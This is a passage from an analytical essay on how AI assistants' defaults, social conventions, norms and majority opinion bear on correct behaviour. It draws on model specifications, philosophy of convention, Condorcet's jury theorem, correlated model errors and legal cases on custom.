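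That version separated defaults by how easily a user can change them. Context alone can override a "guideline", so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override other defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) puts truthfulness and objectivity in this group, because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

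The same article describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. If the guess is about what the user wants, the default is justified by the user's most likely intention. But OpenAI has defaults mainly so that people can anticipate what the model will do and steer it from there. That reason supports any stable and well-publicised default, even one that most users dislike. The rule about truthfulness can't rest on a guess about preferences, because it holds even when the context suggests that the user would enjoy some flattery. It is better defended as a policy, since people who rely on a false answer may lose a lot and can't easily tell that it is false.

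OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states the aim that models "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The revision removed most of the detailed rules about style. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, style should now depend more on users' preferences. Frequency in training data then matters less if these are the preferences of the person asking, but more if they are those of users in general.

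The revision also added a default of following relevant social norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists relevant social and professional norms as part of what OpenAI means by care. These norms could be descriptive (what people usually do) or prescriptive (what people should do). In an office where most people pad their expenses, only the descriptive reading would support padding a claim. The word "care" favours the prescriptive reading, and so does "professional", since professions usually have codes that some of their members break.

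*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version of the spec that limits guesses about intention. The passage warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces the user's judgement with its own. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of regret as though the user had already decided against sending it. Even if 90% of people regret such emails, the model should not use that frequency as a reason to quietly soften the next one.

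OpenAI appeals most plainly to user preference when it adjusts its products. It reports in its *Model Release Notes* that on 10 January 2026 it reduced the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, because "we observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small reduction in February after testing. OpenAI describes the goal as a balance between quality and speed, so it did not consider popularity alone. Still, users notice a delay at once, but they may never notice that a few more seconds would have caught a mistake. If 90% of users save ten seconds and the rest get a worse answer to a legal question, the change could be a bad one even if users do prefer speed. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

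Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks that the October revision widened the gap. On defaults, though, the constitution is more explicit about policy than the Spec. The January 2026 version suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. It says that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and that others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they could do so little with the answer.

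The same reasoning applies to the biscuit recipe. Anthropic multiplies frequency by what is at stake, so the most common kind of sender doesn't automatically determine the answer. However, the result depends on how accurately the model pictures who is asking, and a model that learned about people from text will tend to imagine those who write a lot or get written about.

Neither document shows what a model does in practice. OpenAI concedes that its production models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because of gaps in training. A rule about defaults can also miss defaults that nobody noticed, such as calling nurses Sarah, which it is unlikely anyone at Anthropic chose.

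### Why an unavoidable default need not be the commonest

An assistant has to do something when the user hasn't specified what they want, and even asking a question is a default. Developers can fairly raise this point in defence of doing what suits most people, but it shows only that there must be some default, not which one it should be.

The objection is much stronger if a wrong assumption does equal harm in either direction. Suppose the only options are A and B, a share p of users want A, and a wrong assumption does harm c. Assuming A then does (1 − p) × c harm on average and assuming B does p × c, so the assistant should assume whichever option most users want. Many everyday defaults come close to meeting these conditions. If most people who ask for a summary want one paragraph, the assistant should write one paragraph, because a summary that is too long is about as annoying as one that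 is too short, and the user can fix either with a few words.

The premise that both mistakes are equally bad fails when one is much worse, as in the nuts example. It also doesn't justify the default when there is a third option, such as leaving out the pronoun or varying the nurse's gender. Developers who defend a default by its popularity should therefore be able to explain why the mistakes are equally bad and why no other option would do better.

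### Asking, signalling and overriding

An assistant can also reduce the harm from wrong guesses. In Sam's case, it could ask about the pronoun first. If answering is a burden of 0.3 units for each user, asking is better than avoiding pronouns, which is a burden of 0.5. But if the letter leaves five such points open, five questions add up to 1.5 units, and most users would rather have had the draft.

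It could instead write "he" and add a note that it has assumed Sam is a man. Say every user loses 0.1 units reading the note, and a user who spots the mistake loses 1 more unit correcting it. If all affected users notice the mistake, the average loss is 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, the lowest of the options so far. If only half notice, the other half still lose 10 units each, and the average rises to 0.65. The note is better than neutral wording only if more than two thirds of the affected users act on it, so it should be placed where people will see it.

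If an assumption is easy to override but the assistant doesn't mention it, the override depends even more on people noticing, because someone who doesn't know the assistant made an assumption has no reason to change it. An override also can't help people outside the conversation, such as Sam or the readers of a million stories about nurses. And a model may follow an override only in part, as happened with the instruction to preserve an author's voice.

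These trade-offs change when the assistant acts on its own. In 2025, OpenAI described the risk that a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. Most people who say this probably do want some files gone, but a wrong deletion does far more harm than a wrong pronoun. Asking a question is also more disruptive, because it may halt a long task while the user is asleep. OpenAI said a model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask about those. Moving the files into a new folder would be better still, because the agent could finish the job and the user could undo it in the morning. As Mowshowitz summarises the current Spec, the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative.

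Memory makes some defaults unnecessary. If the user referred to Sam as "she" last week, the assistant can do the same. The current Spec has new guidance on using such context and warns against generalising too far from it. One request for a short answer doesn't show that the user always wants short answers, and a user who mentions a church hasn't revealed their views on divorce. A model that infers a user's views from what similar people usually think is still guessing from frequency, but within a smaller group and often with more confidence.

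An override also has to work when somebody uses it. Since September 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to choose a longer thinking time than the standard one. In January 2026, an OpenAI update that shortened the standard time also shortened a longer setting, called Extended, by mistake. Users who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than before for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

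## Conventions: where common practice settles what is right

A default that suits most users is usually a guess about what they want. On some questions, however, common practice makes one answer correct. If someone asks an assistant which side of the road to drive on in Britain, "the left" is correct because British drivers keep left. If they all changed sides, the correct answer would change too.

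### Two drivers on a narrow road

David Lewis explained how this works in a 1969 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) says that Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people can match their actions in more than one way and all gain by doing so. Suppose two drivers, A and B, approach each other on a narrow road. Passing safely is worth 1 to each, and a collision is worth 0. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

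| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both keep left, neither can do better by changing sides alone, because they would then collide. The same is true if both keep right. The table favours neither side, so two people who had never seen traffic would have no reason to prefer one.

Drivers who have seen traffic do have a reason to choose one side. If a share p of oncoming drivers keep left, driver A passes safely with probability p by keeping left and 1 − p by keeping right, so left is better whenever p is more than half. Here A can choose a side from frequency alone. But the road would still be very dangerous with only a bare majority on one side. If 60% of drivers kept left, A would collide with four in ten oncoming cars even when keeping left.

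Lewis therefore required much more than a majority. Under his definition, keeping left is a convention among British drivers if:

(1) They all keep left.

(2) They all expect the others to keep left.

(3) They have much the same preferences about who drives where.

(4) If all but one keep left, everyone wants the last driver to keep left too.

(5) If all but one kept right instead, everyone would want the last driver to keep right.

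The drivers must also know all this, know that the others know it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

Condition (5) makes the choice of side arbitrary, while (4) explains why drivers ought to respect it. Someone who keeps right in Britain acts against their own preferences and everyone else's, and Lewis thought that, other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both. He concluded that conventions tend to become norms. In this case, we can soundly infer what drivers should do from what they commonly do, given that they want to avoid collisions, which hardly anyone would deny.

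The philosophers Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor object that Lewis's definition contains no "ought", so a group could meet every condition without anyone thinking its members should conform. Gilbert also describes a social circle whose convention is to send thank-you notes after dinner parties, though few people still send them. Lewis would have to say that this convention has lapsed. If Gilbert is right that it hasn't, counting the notes would be a poor way to find it. The dispute matters less for driving, where everyone has a good reason to keep left even without an added "ought".

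How often people have driven on each side of the road matters to drivers only because it helps them predict which side others will use. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Bicchieri (2017), in *Diagnosing Norms*, suggests that the change went smoothly because nobody wanted to stay on the left once they expected everyone else to be on the right. A language model trained on Swedish text from before that date could have learned the frequencies perfectly, but its advice to drive on the left would have been dangerous after the switch.

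### Words, spellings and forms of address

English speakers use the word "cow" because others do, not because its sound suits cows, and anyone who wants to be understood has a reason to join them. Lewis argued that a group uses a language when its members follow a convention of truthfulness and trust, in which speakers try to say what is true in that language and listeners believe them. Critics reply that this is unlike the convention of driving on one side of the road, because a liar gains from other people's honesty while a driver gains nothing by keeping to the wrong side. But even a liar has to use "cow" in the usual sense for the lie to work, so the objection does not refute the simpler claim that usage determines what words mean.

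With spelling, it matters whose usage you count. Suppose 60% of the posts on a forum contain "definately". Most of those writers would accept a correction, because they were trying to spell the word as dictionaries and editors do. So the forum's most common spelling is a mistake by its writers' own standard. If writers stopped accepting the correction and editors stopped making it, "definately" would become a correct spelling.

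Forms of address work similarly. A French speaker says "tu" to a friend and "vous" to a judge, and nobody can make "tu" respectful in court just by meaning it respectfully. But usage doesn't settle everything about how to address a person. Even if most Elizabeths in an office go by Liz, people should call a colleague Elizabeth if she asks them to.

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, makes a much broader claim for usage. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write, and considered frequency of use its main organising principle. On this view, rules of grammar are frequent patterns and exceptions are infrequent ones. Errors become norms when they are frequent enough, and a norm that falls out of use becomes an error. For example, the Latin word for 18 meant "two from twenty". Speakers gradually replaced it with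 forms modelled on the simpler words for other numbers, such as the Italian *diciotto*, "ten and eight", and an Italian who said "two from twenty" today would be making a mistake.

Borchmann uses this view to defend language models against linguists who object that models can't distinguish correct use from likely use. If correct use is simply frequent use, a model that learns the frequencies has learned what is correct.

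Mańczak's view is persuasive as an account of how languages change, but it doesn't explain what makes a use correct. The plural "oxes" is a mistake, even though it follows the most common pattern in English and "oxen" follows a very rare one. Borchmann could answer that "oxen" is the usual plural of that particular word. The same answer would cover "teh", which is more common online than many correct words but much rarer than "the". But it works only if we already know that the writer of "teh" meant "the", and we can't learn that by counting letters.

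Frequency isn't necessary for correctness either. "The bishop's tortoise resents Tuesdays" was good English the first time someone wrote it, but the same words in reverse order would not have been. In an example Lewis used, a church sexton hangs one lantern in the belfry if enemy soldiers are coming by land and two if by sea. Once the sexton and the person watching for the signal have agreed on the code, two lanterns mean "by sea" the first time anyone hangs them.

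According to Borchmann, models and people form new sentences by analogy, extending the patterns they have learned. But past use can be extended in more than one way. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem, and Saul Kripke illustrated it in 1982 with arithmetic. In his example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Their past answers fit both operations, so those answers can't show that 125 is correct and 5 is a mistake. A longer record would only move the problem to larger numbers.

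The economist Robert Sugden applies the same point to conventions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A partner who has always made one choice may be following the rule "do this until a certain date, then do the other". Swedish drivers followed such a rule in 1967. Sugden concludes that people can coordinate only if they already share a sense of which patterns will continue.

People largely share that sense, and they correct one another when someone departs from it. A model can learn from these corrections, as Borchmann could point out, because they are also things people say and write. But there are only finitely many corrections, and they too have to be extended to new cases. Kripke's argument shows that the frequency of past answers is not enough to make a model's answer correct. It doesn't imply that models will go wrong, since they usually extend patterns as people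 do. Usage still determines what "cow" means, as long as usage includes what speakers accept and correct as well as what they say.

### Habits, conventions and requirements

Most people use umbrellas when it rains, but nobody has to. Bicchieri calls such a pattern a custom, which people prefer to follow whatever others do. A simple test is to ask what people would do if everyone else stopped. They would still use umbrellas, whereas a driver would switch sides of the road if all the other drivers did. Bicchieri recalls computing students at Carnegie Mellon University who wore shorts and flip-flops in the winter snow. Other people found them strange but kept their own coats on.

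When a practice does depend on other people, Bicchieri asks which of two kinds of belief keeps it going. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others will do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. A rule is a social norm if people prefer to follow it on condition that they believe most of their reference network follow it and most think they ought to. A reference network is the people whose conduct and opinions matter to the choice, and they may live far away.

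| Practice | Would people continue if others stopped? | Do others think one ought to do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using an umbrella in the rain | Yes | No |
| Wearing very high heels because they are in fashion | Mostly not | No |
| Keeping left in Britain | No | Yes, but drivers would do it anyway |
| Waiting one's turn in a queue | Often not | Yes, and many would jump the queue otherwise |

Most people in the relevant group do each of these things, so a count of behaviour would look much the same for every row. The rows differ in people's reasons for doing them. Frequency is also easy to fake. Bicchieri mentions coffee-shop staff who put their own money in the tip jar so that customers will think others have tipped.

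*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, bases norms on shared patterns of approval and disapproval, whether people express them through law, gossip or a car horn. Skilled woodworking is a norm in this sense because people praise it, but it isn't a convention, since woodworkers do it mainly so that the joints hold. Manufacturers follow a convention when they match the nut and bolt sizes already in use, but these sizes aren't a norm because manufacturers don't need the threat of disapproval to adopt them.

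To show what people disapprove of, Leibo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mathew and Boyd told Turkana herders in Kenya about a warrior who contributed too little to a cattle raid. The herders were more willing to criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or forbid their daughter to marry him when he was a coward than when he was merely unskilled. Dislike of unhelpful fighters alone would not explain the difference.

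The theory takes its idea of convention from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, for whom a convention is a pattern that people copy because of precedent. Opening a stuck jar with hot water isn't a convention, since people do it because it works, even though they learn it from their parents. Leibo and colleagues test for a convention by imagining different precedents. If all of a person's memories of greetings were changed so that everyone said "duck duck duck" instead of "hello", that person would start saying it too.

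A base model would pass this test for many things that aren't conventions. If a developer edited its corpus so that nobody used an umbrella, the model would probably describe people walking through the rain without one, though real people would keep using them. A model that follows precedent this way doesn't need to learn which precedents matter to people only because others follow them.

Under Millikan's definition, people can also keep up a convention out of inertia or lack of imagination. Such a convention gives nobody a reason to conform. Inferring "you should do it" from "this is a convention" requires something closer to Lewis's conditions.

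Even if norms are based on approval, an observer still has to count to judge which approvals are typical, and this is easy to get wrong. Leibo and colleagues point out that people often share outrage on social media to show which group they belong to, and that many such posts together can create an illusion of unanimity.

### Norms that most people privately reject

Sometimes most members of a group dislike a norm but each believes that the others support it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. People see others conforming, assume they mean it, and keep quiet for fear of ridicule or punishment. Their own conformity then misleads everyone else.

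Bicchieri discusses survey figures from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, on female genital cutting among women aged 15 to 49. They include:

| Country | Prevalence | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Djibouti, 2006 | 93.1% | 36.6% |
| Sudan, 2006 | 89.3% | 23.7% |
| Mali, 2007 | 85.2% | 76% |
| Burkina Faso, 2006 | 72.5% | 11.1% |
| Chad, 2004 | 44.9% | 49.4% |

Anyone who inferred approval from prevalence would have been about right in Chad and badly wrong in Burkina Faso. Bicchieri does not treat the gaps between prevalence and approval as proof of pluralistic ignorance. The surveys recorded women's own opinions but not their beliefs about what other women thought, so some may have known that others agreed with them and still felt forced to continue the practice. Part of the gap may reflect a change of opinion over time, since most of these women underwent the procedure as girls,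 when older relatives made the decision.

If most families privately oppose cutting, the practice fails Lewis's condition (4), because they don't want the last family to conform. It can still be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because her definition depends on people's beliefs about others, which may be false. It is also a norm for Leibo and colleagues as long as people conventionally condemn families who refuse. These two accounts help anyone trying to end a hated practice by explaining why it survives, but they don't imply that anyone ought to follow it. A model could accurately tell a mother that her neighbours will expect her daughter to undergo cutting, but it would be wrong for the model to advise it.

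Accurate figures can sometimes weaken a practice that rests on mistaken beliefs about other people. Campaigns on American campuses have told students that their peers drink less than they think, and Bicchieri reports that this can work when drinking depends only on what students believe others do. Accurate figures are not enough when people also fear punishment. A mother who learns that most of her neighbours dislike female genital cutting still needs to know that they won't shun her daughter for being uncut.

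### Conventions that do harm

A convention can meet all of Lewis's conditions and still be worse than the alternative. Before 1967, Swedes drove on the left, although most of their cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Suppose passing safely was worth 1 to each driver when both kept left and 2 when both kept right. All drivers would have been better off if everyone kept right, but a driver would have gained by switching only once more than a third of the others had. Individual drivers were therefore right to keep left until the government changed the convention, as it was right to do.

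Lewis's conditions also leave out anyone who isn't a party to the convention. Bicchieri notes that residents of Brazilian favelas punish stealing within their group but not stealing from outsiders. Every resident might prefer this arrangement, but that doesn't justify it to the people they rob. The same objection applies to genital cutting even where every adult supports it, because the girls have no say.

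Leibo and colleagues accept that a society's sense of what is appropriate can go wrong, and they call such cases pathological. One example comes from Babcock and others, who found that women volunteered for unrewarding tasks at work more often than men, received more requests to do them and accepted more of the requests. Leibo and colleagues also list doing one's share of administrative work as appropriate behaviour that benefits everyone, so the same norm can help an organisation and unfairly burden some of its members. Their other examples of pathological norms include slavery, which many societies considered appropriate, and manners that suppress political talk and so hide how unpopular an authoritarian regime is.

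The paper judges these cases by whether they help or damage "collective flourishing", which includes cooperation, adaptation and innovation that benefit society as a whole. This standard is reasonable, but it doesn't come from patterns of approval, which would have supported slavery in a slave society.

### Whose convention it is

A convention gives people a reason to act only if they deal with others who follow it. Leibo and colleagues call the group of people who maintain a convention its scope. That group may be one family that always washes its hands on coming home, or a whole society that disapproves of littering. A training corpus mixes conventions of every scope. People in most countries drive on the right, so text about driving may well favour the right overall, but driving on the right in London could be fatal.

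Mixing communities can also produce a frequency found in none of them. Suppose 70% of the posts about schools come from a country where 90% of pupils call teachers by their first names, and 30% from a country where 10% do. Across all the posts, 66% of pupils use first names. A model that used first names at that rate would be wrong about a third of the time in the first country and most of the time in the second.

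The text may also be out of date. Bicchieri points out that characters in the television series *The Sopranos* try to live by Italian customs that modern Italians have long abandoned.

Even when a model distinguishes between two groups, it may miss a good compromise. Leibo and colleagues observe that people usually say only what they like best ("this is how we do it around here"), not what they would accept as second best. For example, one community might greet guests by bowing and another by hugging, though both would be happy with a handshake. Their members would write often about bows and hugs but almost never about handshakes. For a wedding between the two communities, a model that relied on frequency would recommend a greeting that half the guests dislike.

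The paper's remedy is to have many AI systems that communities can customise, because a single standard would be a "lowest common denominator" that pleases nobody. A comedy-writing assistant could swear, for example, while an assistant for a kindergarten could not. This sensibly addresses differences of scope, but it does little about hidden dissent. Somebody has to tell the developer what the community accepts, and if most members dislike a norm but are afraid to object, that person will probably report the norm as accepted.

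### When a model's phrasing becomes a norm

Models also add to the common practice that later writers and models learn from. *Technohybridism*, by Liapis and Panagopoulos, collects several estimates of how much writing involves them. Writers used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By late that year, models had helped to write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. Current shares may well be higher. If models also push personal writing towards one polished style, they influence common practice well beyond the workplace.

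There is some evidence that people pick up models' word choices. Yakura and others found that words typical of model output have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. That trend could have other causes, but they also found in experiments that people adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure.

Liapis and Panagopoulos propose three signs that a common phrase has become a norm. The first is correction, when editors, teachers or software treat other wordings as errors. The second is expectation, when people expect others to use the phrase and believe that others expect it of them, much as in Bicchieri's definition of a norm. The third is codification, when templates, style guides or marking schemes include the phrase.

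Suppose a teacher uses a model to draft comments on essays, colleagues reuse the comments, and the school copies their wording into its marking scheme. Pupils who write differently then lose marks, even if nobody knows that a model chose the words. Codifying a phrase can also make it binding when it is rare, since one marking scheme may govern thousands of essays. Liapis and Panagopoulos present this as a possibility and report no systematic evidence so far that model-made phrases have acquired any of the three signs.

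Even if a phrase that a model uses often became very common, other writers would seldom have a reason to adopt it. Drivers have to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, but writers don't have to use the same phrase, because readers understand "examine" as easily as "delve into". The phrase's popularity is also weak evidence that it is a good one, because thousands of writers who accept the same model's suggestion have not each searched for the best wording.

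Some writers seem to have found a word less acceptable because it had become so common. After "delve" became known as a word that ChatGPT often used, its use in the abstracts of scientific preprints fell markedly. Geng and Trotta, who studied the decline, think that authors had changed how they select and edit model output.

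## Common practice as evidence of what is right

The popularity of a phrase would be better evidence of its quality if each writer had weighed several phrases and chosen this one, instead of accepting the same model's suggestion. Even then, popularity would only be a sign of quality, as a full restaurant is a sign of good food. It would not make the phrase good, whereas keeping left is correct in Britain because other drivers do it.

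People who treat common practice as evidence of what is right may think that so many people are unlikely to be wrong, or that a practice would not have lasted if it didn't work. Others defend common practice because they think a majority is entitled to decide, whether or not it is right.

### Many judges

The argument from numbers runs as follows:

(1) The question has a right answer that doesn't depend on how people vote.

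(2) Each person is more likely than not to give that answer.

(3) People's answers are independent of one another.

(4) So the answer of a large majority is very probably right.

The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet proved a theorem of this form in 1785. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, an odd number of people choose between two answers by majority vote. Each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their chances of being right are independent. The majority's chance of being right then grows with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For n judges, it is the sum of

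C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k judges who are right.

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. On average, about 61 of the 101 judges will be right, and the number rarely differs from that by more than 10. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer judges are right.

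The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are usually wrong. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. If 60% of people think Sydney is the capital of Australia because they have heard of it more often than Canberra, asking more people makes it more likely that a majority will choose Sydney.

Premise (1) rules out conventions, since British drivers are not estimating which side of the road is correct, but it doesn't rule out moral questions. According to the encyclopedia, even a standard that a society has constructed for itself would satisfy the premise, as long as the standard exists before the vote.

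A percentage alone doesn't show how strong a majority's evidence is. For independent judges who are each right with probability p, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the winning answer is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), where d is its lead in votes. With p = 0.6, a vote of 6 to 4 makes the winner 69% likely to be right. A vote of 600 to 400 has the same percentages, but the lead of 200 makes the winner almost certain to be right.

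Premise (3) fails most often. A secret ballot doesn't secure independence, because even jurors who never speak to each other have heard the same witnesses, and a witness who lies well will mislead most of them at once. Suppose three quarters of questions are straightforward and each person gets 70% of them right, while the rest are misleading and each person gets 30% of them right. Each person is then right 60% of the time. But the majority of a huge crowd will be right on three quarters of the questions and wrong on the rest, and adding more people won't change that. The crowd will split about 70 to 30 on both kinds of question, so nobody can tell from the size of the majority which kind it was.

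### Copies and common sources

Correlation measures how far judges tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For N equally competent judges with an average correlation of ρ, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share who are right as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

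For n independent judges the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be just as precise:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 texts with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. A million texts would hardly add anything, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 here.

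The formula assumes that every text is equally likely to be right, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. The formula describes only the precision of the average. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) notes that the majority's chance of being right can vary a good deal even when the correlations between pairs stay the same.

Suppose again that each text is right 60% of the time. If the 1,000 texts consist of ten independent originals and 99 copies of each, the correlation between texts is about 0.1 and the majority is right 73% of the time, counting a tie as a coin toss. Now suppose instead that each writer either works alone or copies a single shared source, which is also right 60% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation is then the square of the probability of copying, so a correlation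 of 0.1 means that about 32% of writers copy. When the source is wrong, only 41% of the texts are right (0.6 × 0.68), so the majority is wrong too. The majority is therefore right 60% of the time, as often as the source alone. The writers could outvote a mistaken source only if fewer than one in six copied it.

Software that removes exact copies before pretraining would reduce the first collection to its ten originals. It would remove almost nothing from the second, in which writers took only the answer from the source and put it in their own words. So a model may learn that 600 texts give one answer and 400 another without any indication of how strong that evidence is. The split is close to proof if the texts are independent, but if they are ten originals copied equally often, it shows only that six sources gave one answer and four gave the other.

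If forty manuscripts of an ancient text share the same odd slip, an editor infers that they descend from one copy and counts them as a single source. Developers could look for shared mistakes in web pages in the same way, though they would miss copied text that contains no mistakes.

Asking several language models for their opinions doesn't solve the problem, since they have learned from much the same text. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of these, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. "Wrong" meant differing from most of 100 human raters, so some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous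 sentence. But the nine models were also worth only about two independent ones on another test with fixed correct answers, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, so better models won't necessarily be more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and suggests overlapping training text as one cause, along with similar post-training and design. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may agree only because the same questions are hard for them. That affects how to explain the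 agreement, but makes little difference to someone who wants a second opinion on a hard question.

### Customs that have lasted

A custom can be evidence that something works even if the people who follow it have never thought about it:

(1) In the past, people tried other practices as well as X.

(2) They tended to keep what worked and drop what didn't.

(3) Conditions have not changed in a way that matters to X.

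(4) So X probably works, even if nobody can explain why.

The politician Edmund Burke made a similar argument in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought each person's own stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a rule can spread without anyone knowing what it is good for, because groups with useful rules prosper and other groups imitate them or lose members to them.

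For example, cooks in Mexico and Central America traditionally treated maize with lime or ash. Farmers in northern Italy and the American South adopted maize without the treatment, and many people who ate little else developed pellagra, which can be fatal. Scientists didn't discover until the twentieth century that the treatment releases a vitamin. Even a clever reformer in 1700 would have seen no reason for the extra work and might have abolished it.

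Premise (2) is plausible only if people can see what works. European doctors bled feverish patients for about two thousand years, and because most patients recover from most fevers anyway, the treatment appeared to work. The number of separate trials also matters, so a custom that an empire imposed on forty provinces should not count as forty independent successes.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill thought it absurd for people to live as though nobody had learned anything before they were born. But he objected that earlier generations may have had too narrow an experience or misread it, and that a custom that suits ordinary circumstances may not suit a person whose circumstances are unusual. The objection about unusual circumstances applies directly to an assistant that gives everybody the customary advice. Mill also held that someone who does a thing merely because it is the custom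 "makes no choice" and so gets no practice in judging, but this would be true even if every custom were excellent, so it is not an objection to custom as evidence.

If everyone always followed custom, nobody would try the alternatives, and premise (1) would gradually become false. Hayek largely agreed, and preferred moral rules that people could break if they accepted the consequences, because better rules could then emerge. So people who trust tested customs have a reason to tolerate those who ignore them.

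Mill's other objection concerns power. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he allowed that a general practice is good evidence when people adopted it after comparing it with others. But no society had tried equality between men and women and found it worse. He argued that men ruled because they were stronger, and that the law then confirmed their rule. An English wife at the time couldn't vote and had little control over her own earnings, so the custom could survive however badly it worked for her. The cooks who treated their maize, by contrast, ate it themselves, so they bore the effects of their own practice.

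Burke could reply that even an unjust custom may hold a society together in ways its critics overlook. That is a good reason to change such customs carefully and watch the results, but it does little to show that they are right. The written record makes them seem more right than they are, because the people a custom harmed have often left little text. For example, several American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read.

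### A right to decide

The argument from fairness doesn't depend on the majority being right:

(1) The people a decision affects have equal claims to make it.

(2) When they disagree, a majority vote respects those claims better than leaving the decision to a few.

(3) Most of them have voted for X.

(4) So the others have a reason to go along with X, even if it is a mistake.

Suppose a town votes to build a bridge at its north end. Residents who wanted it at the south end shouldn't obstruct the builders, but they needn't conclude that they were mistaken. An unsafe design would remain unsafe if the town voted for it.

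Do the people whose text and ratings shape a model have a right of this kind? Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time for, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise authority, so that their choices count because of who they are. OpenAI's researchers described an early assistant, InstructGPT, as aligned to "our preferences", and chose raters partly because they agreed with the researchers. Those raters were extending OpenAI's judgement and had not been asked to exercise authority of their own.

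Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority over what a model does, but that a random or representative group might, if the developer had agreed to accept its decisions. This seems right, but few hired raters belong to such a group or work under such an agreement. A developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the company can't defend the result as the public's choice.

The writers of scraped text have an even weaker claim to decide how others should behave. Someone who complained online about a customer who didn't tip was not voting on what a chatbot should tell strangers. A person who posts a thousand times also has far more influence on the corpus than one who posts once, and a person who never posts has none. Writers may have a claim to be paid or to have their text left out, but neither would give them authority over other people's behaviour.

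A developer might argue that the corpus at least reflects more people than the company employs. That is a fair reason to consult it as evidence of what people think, although a representative survey would be better. But the people whose writing is in the corpus didn't vote on how the model should behave, and the developer remains responsible for what the model says.

The distinction between deciding and being correct matters most when a question has both a factual and a political side. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne would leave that choice to a representative public, though its decision could not change who won. One could object that a majority should not keep a fact from someone who asks for it.

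### How the law uses custom

Courts often have to decide whether common practice was good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the American judge Learned Hand considered the case of two tugs that each lost a coal barge in a gale in March 1928. The tugs had passed a safe anchorage the night before. A radio forecast that evening warned of stronger winds, but neither master heard it, because their own radios were broken and the tugs' owner had not supplied any. Only one towing company regularly supplied radios.

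Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that common prudence never sets the standard, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". An adequate radio cost little, worked fairly reliably and could receive two forecasts a day. Hand held the tugs liable, and also the barges, which had been unfit for the weather.

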